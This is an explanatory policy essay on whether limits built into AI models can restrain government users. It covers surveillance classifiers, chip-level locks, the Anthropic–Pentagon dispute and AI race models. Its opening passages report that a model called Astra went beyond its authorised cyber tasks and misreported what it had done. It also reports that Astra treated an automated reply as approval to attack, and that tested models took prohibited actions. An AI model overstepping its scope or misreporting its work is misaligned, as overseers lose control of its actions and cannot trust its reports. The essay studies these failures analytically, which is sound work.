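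Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated the reply as approval even after noting that it was probably automated. Requiring an agent to ask first is therefore a weak safeguard unless someone with authority answers.

The AISI figures have weaknesses. AISI ran the tests with Astra's cyber classifiers off, and the model may have behaved differently because it had noticed signs that the environment was simulated. Some of the increase may also reflect greater skill, since a less capable model might attempt such an attack and fail. But other models overstepped too. AISI had reported in July that every model it tested sometimes took out-of-scope or prohibited actions in its cyber evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

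The difference between the two sets of results suggests that developers can train away known failures without removing the wider tendency. A programme that relied only on its own tests could greatly overestimate how well its limits hold.

OpenAI planned to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's own standards in internal tests. The model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, and it misreported what it had done more often than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

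The same model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that Jain told the Wall Street Journal it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. An access barrier can block an agent just as a broken tool can, and training that rewards finishing the job may teach it to get past either. This trade-off would probably be sharper in a national project, because a sponsor in a hurry would want persistence. The shelved launch also shows that a limit can weaken from one version to the next, so developers have to test it again each time.

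### Building in a ban on mass domestic surveillance

Suppose a developer sells a model to a government agency on the condition that the agency will not use it for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over a condition of this kind. The developer first has to decide what the words mean. "Mass" has to be defined, either by the number of people watched or by whether each person is individually under suspicion. "Domestic" could refer to where people are or to their citizenship. "Surveillance" may or may not include analysing location records that the agency has bought legally from a data broker.

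A developer might adopt a rule against analysing personal data about large numbers of people inside the country without individual legal authority. It can train the model to refuse clear violations, such as a request to list everyone who attended a protest. But an analyst might instead upload a table of phone locations and ask which phones often travel together. A transport planner, an epidemiologist or an investigator with a court order might ask the same question. The coordinates may show that the phones are in Ohio, but the table doesn't show whether a judge approved the search or what the agency will do with the answer.

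The analyst could tell the model that a court had approved the work, and the model would have no way to check. If it refused whenever it lacked proof, it would be useless for lawful investigations. If it accepted the analyst's word, the limit would depend on the honesty of the agency it was supposed to restrain. This is a particular problem with Mythos 5.1, which accepts such claims more readily than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It also handled test conversations about tracking and surveillance worse than Mythos 5 when it had no standing instructions.

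Anthropic now tests for some less obvious cases. One set of simulated conversations, mainly about influence operations, includes profiling dissidents and activists, and some of the harmful work looks like ordinary tasks of classifying posts or structuring data. The simulated users gradually reveal their purpose, which a careful official would not need to do.

Filtering the training data would be little help. Matching records and finding groups in a table are standard methods that the agency needs for its permitted work, so the developer can't leave them out of the training data. The sensitive information is in the agency's own files and reaches the model in the prompt. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering failed when information was supplied that way.

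A classifier could look for signs of bulk surveillance, such as long lists of names with home addresses. Suppose it caught 95 per cent of forbidden jobs and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of permitted ones. If an agency ran 100,000 jobs, of which 100 were forbidden, it would catch 95 of those and raise 999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in eleven would be real. Someone with clearance to see the files and enough independence to object would have to examine all 1,094 alarms.

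Tiered access would only confirm that the customer was the agency. The developer could give the agency a version with stricter surveillance rules, but vetting the agency would not show which analysts had a warrant for which search.

Controlling the servers gives a developer the best chance of detecting mass surveillance. An agency could make 300,000 requests, each about one person, and each would look like an individual investigation. Only someone who could see all the requests together would notice the total. The developer could require the agency to explain any total above a set threshold. But the developer would need access to the agency's usage records, which the agency may classify, and could not monitor the total at all if the agency ran the model on its own computers.

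The model and its classifiers can therefore stop crude violations, and perhaps discourage officials who would have to disguise what they were doing. They can't determine whether a particular search is lawful when that depends on facts outside the request. In those cases, enforcing the rule still requires a person who knows the facts and has the power to stop the work.

### Who holds the weights, and what chips could add

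Every one of these limits weakens once the user holds the weights. The holder can run the model without classifiers, ignore the access tiers and retrain it to stop refusing. Filtering the training data leaves a gap in the model's knowledge, but the holder can supply the missing information or train the model on it for long enough. A permissive action link stays inside the warhead when the weapon changes hands, whereas copied weights come without the safeguards that ran on the developer's servers. In a fully centralised project, the government would hold the weights from the start.

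Hardware might offer some protection. Many processors check that their built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature before running it. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, can also shield their computations from the rest of the computer and issue a signed statement of how they are configured. A developer could encrypt a model's weights and release the key only to chips whose statements showed an approved set-up, with its classifiers in place. An agency could then keep the machines in its own building without being able to copy or retrain the model.

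That protection would have to hold against an owner with physical access to the machines and plenty of time. In 2025, academic researchers with such access extracted secret keys from comparable protections in Intel and AMD server processors. Wiesner had warned Kennedy of much the same weakness in nuclear locks.

Engineers have proposed other controls that would limit where and how people use chips. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, or be unable to connect to enough other chips to train a frontier model. It could also help verify its location by measuring how long signals take to reach known servers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. Such controls are mainly useful against smugglers and foreign rivals, and would leave the American government free to use its own chips.

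Chipmakers have tried to restrict what a chip is used for, and the results are not encouraging. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected the calculations for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia soon accidentally removed the restriction from one model in a software release, and by 2022 outside programmers had defeated it more widely. Mining was an easy use to restrict because it relied on a distinctive calculation.

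An AI chip mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and it does much the same arithmetic whether the model is translating a broadcast or sorting protesters, so it has no practical way to detect surveillance. It might be able to distinguish training from ordinary use, because training has to change the weights. A chip that could run a model but not change its weights would address the central weakness, but this is still a research goal, not an established safeguard against a determined government.

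Even if a lock on the chips worked, whoever held its keys would control it. If the government ran the project, it could hold the keys itself or order the chipmaker to provide new software. The lock would restrain the government only if someone outside its command held a key it needed, as the British did with the Thor missile.

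## Will a government accept limits that its supplier has built in?

From 2024 the US Department of Defense used Anthropic's models under two limits on what it could do with them. It later decided that no supplier should restrict it more than the law does. When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the government tried to bar the company from all federal work. A judge in California struck down most of those measures in August 2026. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion from defence contracts, and the department has stopped using Anthropic's products.

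### What Anthropic sold and what it held back

The fullest account of the government's relationship with Anthropic is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on facts that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

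Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision.

Both bans existed only in the contract, so Anthropic was relying on the Pentagon's promise to obey them. Anthropic supplied a finished model, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested it before anyone used it. After that, Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

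At first the Pentagon didn't treat the bans as a security problem. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The government later emphasized a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude refused some requests from public health staff. The staff were using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

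### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

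Such a clause leaves the Constitution, the statutes and the laws of war in place, but it changes who sets any further limits. The executive branch interprets many of these laws for its own operations, often in secret, and can rewrite its own policies. Under Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon needed the company's agreement to change the two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the bans on different grounds. He thought Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. This objection might disappear as models improve. He wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways that existing law did not anticipate. A better model would make that problem worse. He also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

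Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Their emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the bans. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander might reasonably see it as a reason not to buy the product.

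On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the government exclude its products from government systems and contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because they treated Claude as both a security risk and a product the government needed.

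Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department made military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

### Two designations

Trump announced on 27 February that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban on contractors would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors.

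Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws with similar names for the risk and different definitions of it.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence measure that Congress drafted in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
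| Court that reviewed the designation | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Just Security, a law and policy journal, described section 3252 as a narrow power to bypass normal contracting in order to protect the military's most sensitive systems. One of its writers called the designation an abuse of that power, meant to settle an ideological dispute over contract terms.

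The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after the announcements. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations and had become more hostile in the press.

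### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. To prove retaliation, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing without the speech.

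Much of the evidence of motive came from the government's own statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because of the company's conduct in the press. The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, but it had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years. The government's lawyers said the Pentagon would still fear hidden changes to the model whatever rights the contract gave it. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment simply by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

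Michael's main technical claim, declared on 17 March, was that Anthropic might shut Claude off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. By the summer the government no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to models already in use, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are opaque. Lin held that due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, which would have let it correct Michael's mistake beforehand.

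She also found that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic. Congress was worried about covert attacks, such as malicious code hidden in a component. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not committing sabotage, even if officials find it hard to trust. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he had not done so. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon relied on one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

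The government's behaviour made the alleged danger hard to believe. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from punishment more than it protects the two bans. She repeatedly noted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts, so her decision does not require the government to accept Anthropic's terms. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

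### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The challenge to the second designation went directly to the appeals court. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

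Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation on 25 September. The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implied a bad motive because it appeared in a list with sabotage and malicious functions. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training the model not to perform certain tasks, regardless of its reasons for doing so.

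This argument did not depend on Anthropic having remote access to Claude, because the company could build a restriction into the model before delivery. The restriction might then take effect months later on a military network that Anthropic could not reach. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

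The majority relied on two incidents. In one, the CDC had trouble with a model's refusals, which showed that a model's training could frustrate a government user. But the CDC was using a commercial product, so the incident is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would have behaved in a weapon system.

The other incident concerned a military operation overseas, and accounts of it differ. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, reports evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. In Lin's account, an unnamed executive questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software vendor, and Amodei then assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The appeals court had to decide only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, not whether Anthropic would really obstruct an operation.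 It resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved.

A better argument for the Pentagon came up at the hearing in May. Anthropic stressed that the deployed model could not change and that the Pentagon had tested it. Katsas replied that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A customer that needs the latest model has to trust the supplier again with each release. Tests help, but a model can pass its developer's tests and still behave differently in someone else's, as OpenAI's experience with Astra showed.

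Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress passed the 2018 law to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the law did not cover an American company openly building safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor could "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

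### Why the results differed

The wording of the two laws accounts for much of the difference. Section 3252 requires an adversary and, as both courts understood it, a bad motive. The appeals court did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but it decided that section 4713 did not require one.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while Katsas concluded that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to cut off the company's private customers, which look much more like punishment than an exclusion from defence contracts does. But the formal designations shared facts and a record, so the breadth of the other measures explains only part of the disagreement.

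The judges also disagreed about procedure. The 2018 law normally requires notice before an exclusion, with an exception for urgent national security needs. According to Mondaq, the majority treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the advance procedures as harmless. Lin thought advance notice might have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's misunderstanding of how the Pentagon ran Claude.

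A trained refusal is more effective than a contract clause because it can take effect even if nobody notices a breach. The appeals court's majority treated this as a reason to exclude the product. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so officials could raise a similar objection to any of those models. Officials would still have to show a significant security risk, but the court gave them broad discretion to decide which refusals created one.

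### What has happened since

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to potentially every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by then.

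The Pentagon has finished removing Anthropic's software. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products." Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic from the wider measures, including the ban on its use across the government. After her decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

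For other companies, the exclusion is narrower than Hegseth originally announced. It covers products that a contractor supplies to the Pentagon or uses to perform a defence contract, so the contractor can generally use Claude in unrelated commercial work. In mid-October Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the ban broadly.

The dispute has still given other suppliers reason to worry that insisting on a limit could lose them other customers as well as the government contract. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to weapons.

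### The suppliers that accepted

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. The extracts OpenAI published permit use for all lawful purposes. They refer to existing law on surveillance and to cases where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control of weapons. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of its safeguards, and that its security-cleared staff would stay involved.

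| | Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Those in the usage policy, excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes |
| Basis of the limits | The supplier's own rules | Existing law and Pentagon policy, with the supplier's safeguards alongside |
| Supplier's access after delivery | None | Cloud service with the supplier's staff involved |
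| Who runs the safeguards | The Pentagon held the model and its monitor | OpenAI |

OpenAI accepted the principle that Anthropic refused. If a limit follows Pentagon policy, the Pentagon may be able to loosen it by changing the policy. But OpenAI has more practical power than Anthropic had, because it runs the safeguards and can notice misuse and perhaps stop it. Michael had accused Anthropic of having the power to interfere with a model in use, which describes OpenAI's arrangement better than it described Claude Gov. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about which company accepted its authority than about which one could interrupt its work.

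In an internal memorandum that later leaked, Amodei called the OpenAI deal's reported "safety layer" "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost its place, so his view should be discounted somewhat. But he had identified a real weakness, because safeguards around a model cannot detect whether a judge has approved a particular search. And if the contract permits everything lawful, OpenAI would have little basis for blocking a surveillance programme that the government's lawyers had approved.

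Hegseth's January order was meant to put the same clause in every supplier's contract. He told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If other vendors will accept terms that one company refuses, that company will find it difficult to preserve a limit by withholding its product. Google had a similar experience with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which it built software to identify objects in drone footage. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts that employees objected to the work. Google let the contract lapse, and the programme continued with other companies.

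Congress could write limits on surveillance or weapons into law rather than leave them to suppliers. A Senate bill that The Vanguard USA mentions would instead address incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reports would help the government learn when a model failed, but Congress might still not learn when a model had worked properly on a task that Americans would object to.

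### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon's case is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can cut off the money, but neither can dismiss Amodei. After the appeals court ruled, Michael wrote that soldiers would "sleep better" knowing that no private company would insert its opinions into the chain of command. The case is also practical, because a missile defence crew needs to know that its equipment will respond and cannot debate the supplier's ethics during an attack.

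The practical argument is strong for a model in a weapon system, but it supports careful testing and clear terms more than unlimited use. Armed forces routinely buy equipment with known limits. Anthropic's bans were general, and the Pentagon knew about them before it signed. The real difficulty is unexpected refusals, which can occur even when the supplier has agreed to an "all lawful uses" clause.

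The democratic argument gives the Pentagon good grounds to reject a supplier's terms, but weaker grounds to pressure the supplier into changing them. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. A term of sale is a weak veto when the buyer can go elsewhere, and OpenAI was ready to sign the same day. It would come closer to a real one if the country needed a capability that only one company could supply. The government's continuing interest in Mythos suggests this could happen. Elected officials would then have a better claim to override the company, but also more reason to seek a law setting out how they could do so.

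A use can also be "lawful" without elected representatives having considered and approved it. Officials can often do something simply because Congress never imagined it would become possible. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties organisations, argued that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from AI surveillance. An agency that once needed hundreds of analysts to connect scattered records may soon need only a model. The law might permit each step, even though the labour of doing it by hand had protected most people until then.

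That gap is the best argument for a supplier's limits. A company that knows what its product can do may see a danger years before Congress acts, and can refuse to contribute to it in the meantime. Anthropic had support on this point from former service secretaries and former national security officials, whose briefs on its side are listed in the docket.

But every supplier has the right to set terms, including those with worse judgement. Another company might refuse to let its model help defend an unpopular ally or enforce a law its founder disliked. People who welcome Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would probably object to some of these refusals. Companies can also remove their limits without a vote. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its Pentagon restrictions during the negotiations, and a company under pressure from investors could drop the rest.

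The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the banned purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, Anthropic's bans would have barely restricted the Pentagon at the time, and the two sides were fighting mainly over who had the authority to set limits. The case shows that the Pentagon would not let a supplier impose even limits it claimed to observe already, but not whether the bans would have held if it had badly wanted to break them. Its reaction gives little reason for optimism.

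The Pentagon was entitled to look for a supplier whose terms it liked. Its use of a security designation is much harder to defend, because it could have let the agreement end and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment contrasted ordinary procurement with the rarely used law that the Pentagon chose. Ordinary procurement would have protected the government's right to choose its tools without attaching a national security label to a company for stating its conditions. But Anthropic's bans would still have stopped affecting the Pentagon once it no longer used Claude. Only Congress or the courts can stop a surveillance programme from using other companies' products, because a supplier can withhold only its own.

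### If the state owned the model

State ownership would remove the Pentagon's fear that a supplier might secretly train its own politics into the next version. Officials would decide what the model should refuse and could examine how engineers had trained it. A defence system could still fail to engage, because a model built in a government laboratory can also misunderstand an order or refuse the wrong one.

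In a government project, no outside company would be there to defend the two bans. Anthropic could hold out because it had other customers, owned the model and could sue. A department inside the same government normally has none of these advantages. If the agency that trained the model wanted to keep a ban on mass surveillance and the Pentagon wanted to remove it, the president could settle the dispute with an order.

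The people building the model would also have less freedom to object. American courts use a balancing test that lets the government restrict its employees' speech more than the public's, and they apply a similar test to contractors when the government uses its contracting power. Lin held that the contractor test didn't apply to Anthropic, because the government had gone far beyond managing a contract, and that the company would have won under it anyway. An engineer employed by the government would start from a weaker legal position than Anthropic did. Secrecy rules might prevent them from describing the problem in public, and they could lose their clearance, as Oppenheimer did in 1954.

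Amodei was able to publish his refusal. The lawsuit later made Michael's memorandum public, and Anthropic could answer it with the friendly email Michael had sent the company two days after writing it. In a classified state programme, the same disagreement might have been a short exchange between two officials, one of whom could order the other to retrain the model.

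## Does a race leave room for limits?

Rivalry makes it harder to keep any limit that slows a programme down, because a competitor without the limit may finish first. A single national project would end the competition among American AI companies, but it could intensify the competition with China. In 2026 some companies paused part of their work after accidents. The American and Chinese governments also began talks on the risks of AI that year, but neither has agreed to go slower.

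### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal account of the problem. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of caution, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as planned with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

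A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range μ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, the teams have similar capabilities and a little recklessness can decide the race.

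Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are then in identical positions, so they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its caution by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning raises its expected payoff from *s*(1 − *e*) to *s*, a difference of *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing its own caution, the gain equals the cost:

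*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*)

Caution cannot exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever μ is at least *ne*. With μ set at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Caution (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 33% |

Adding teams to a race makes each team less cautious. Each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI more dangerous, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

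Armstrong and colleagues mention that the model leaves out varying levels of enmity between teams, uncertainty about how safe each team is, and races that unfold in stages. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. In a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, readers suggested adding a government regulator and noted that some safety work may also make an AI more effective, in which case caution would slow a team less. The model also gives teams no chance to learn from a small accident before a large one.

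The race model leaves out what the winner does with an AI that works, which is its most important omission for built-in limits. Caution in the race model means precautions against disaster. A ban on mass domestic surveillance adds almost nothing to the time needed to train an AI, so a race to finish first gives a developer little reason to drop it. The developer has much more reason to drop lengthy testing, or a rule that a board must approve each new AI, because they cause delays.

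### Merging the American teams

A team with no rivals gains nothing from haste, so in this model it would take full precautions. That is much of why a national project appeals to people who worry about safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number. But they found that more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

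The problem returns if there is a foreign rival. Suppose four American companies are racing one Chinese project, and each team regards any other's success as a disaster. If all five are equally likely to win, each team faces an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Merging the four companies lowers that to 50 per cent if the two remaining teams have equal odds, which is still high.

The merger might also increase enmity, since governments probably mind losing to each other more than companies do. If enmity among the five teams was only 0.3, the chance of disaster was 33 per cent, and two fully hostile national projects would raise it to 50 per cent. In this example, the merger makes the race safer only if enmity among the five teams was already above 0.4. Nobody can measure enmity that precisely, but a national project that greatly alarmed other countries could cancel the benefit of having fewer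 teams.

### Would a national project provoke an attack?

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments act rationally to protect their survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. If both hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished.

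They consider three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might hide the project, but its construction and electricity use would probably give it away. Or China might hold back because it expected to win. Only a very close race would give it that confidence, and then neither side would have time to spare for safety.

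Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the project's results, the American lead shrinks, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

Even a project that avoided war could lose control of its AI, or give the few people in charge of it enough power to overthrow democracy at home. The remedy would be an AI that follows moral or constitutional principles over its operators' instructions, which Katzke and Futerman compare to soldiers refusing illegal orders. This would build a limit on the sponsor into the AI, but they doubt that a hurried, secret project would have the time or outside scrutiny to develop it.

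*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) favours military competition in AI but rejects a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They picture the US-China commission's proposal as a desert compound that satellites could easily find and missiles could destroy. Burying the data centres could make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

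Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if a country sought a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data. If that failed, rivals might attack cooling systems or power plants through computer networks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The researchers call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter any country from seeking such a monopoly.

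A threat of sabotage would limit the sponsor from outside, which no contract or law has reliably done. But it would limit only how powerful an AI the sponsor could build, not how the sponsor used it. If the American government used a data centre to watch Americans, China would have little reason to bomb it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that such a stand-off would be stable only while countries could both see and damage each other's projects. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier development. They think a US national project could push China into an arms race or into threatening sabotage. In their judgement, such a project would carry high risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule, but a low risk of misuse by outsiders. They judge that today's lightly regulated private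 development carries medium risks of war and authoritarian rule, and high risks of misuse and loss of control.

The argument that a national project would provoke an attack is weaker if AI improves gradually and spreads quickly between countries. A lead would then be worth less, and rivals would have less reason to start a war over it. Katzke and Futerman concede this but reply that the case for racing would weaken too. They also cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly turned to military force, though the players faced much lower stakes than real leaders would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

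### Could rivals agree to hold back?

Supporters of racing often see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers make the race a trust dilemma. Each country would prefer to hold back if the other did, and would race only because it feared the other was racing.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why they think inspections would not have to be perfect.

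The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If a government valued it at 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to exceed 50 per cent. If the value were above 10, the government would race even if it were certain its rival would hold back. A leader who felt confident of controlling superintelligence might well value racing alone that highly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses another model to argue that a large enough prize for finishing first can keep competitors racing however terrible the shared catastrophe would be.

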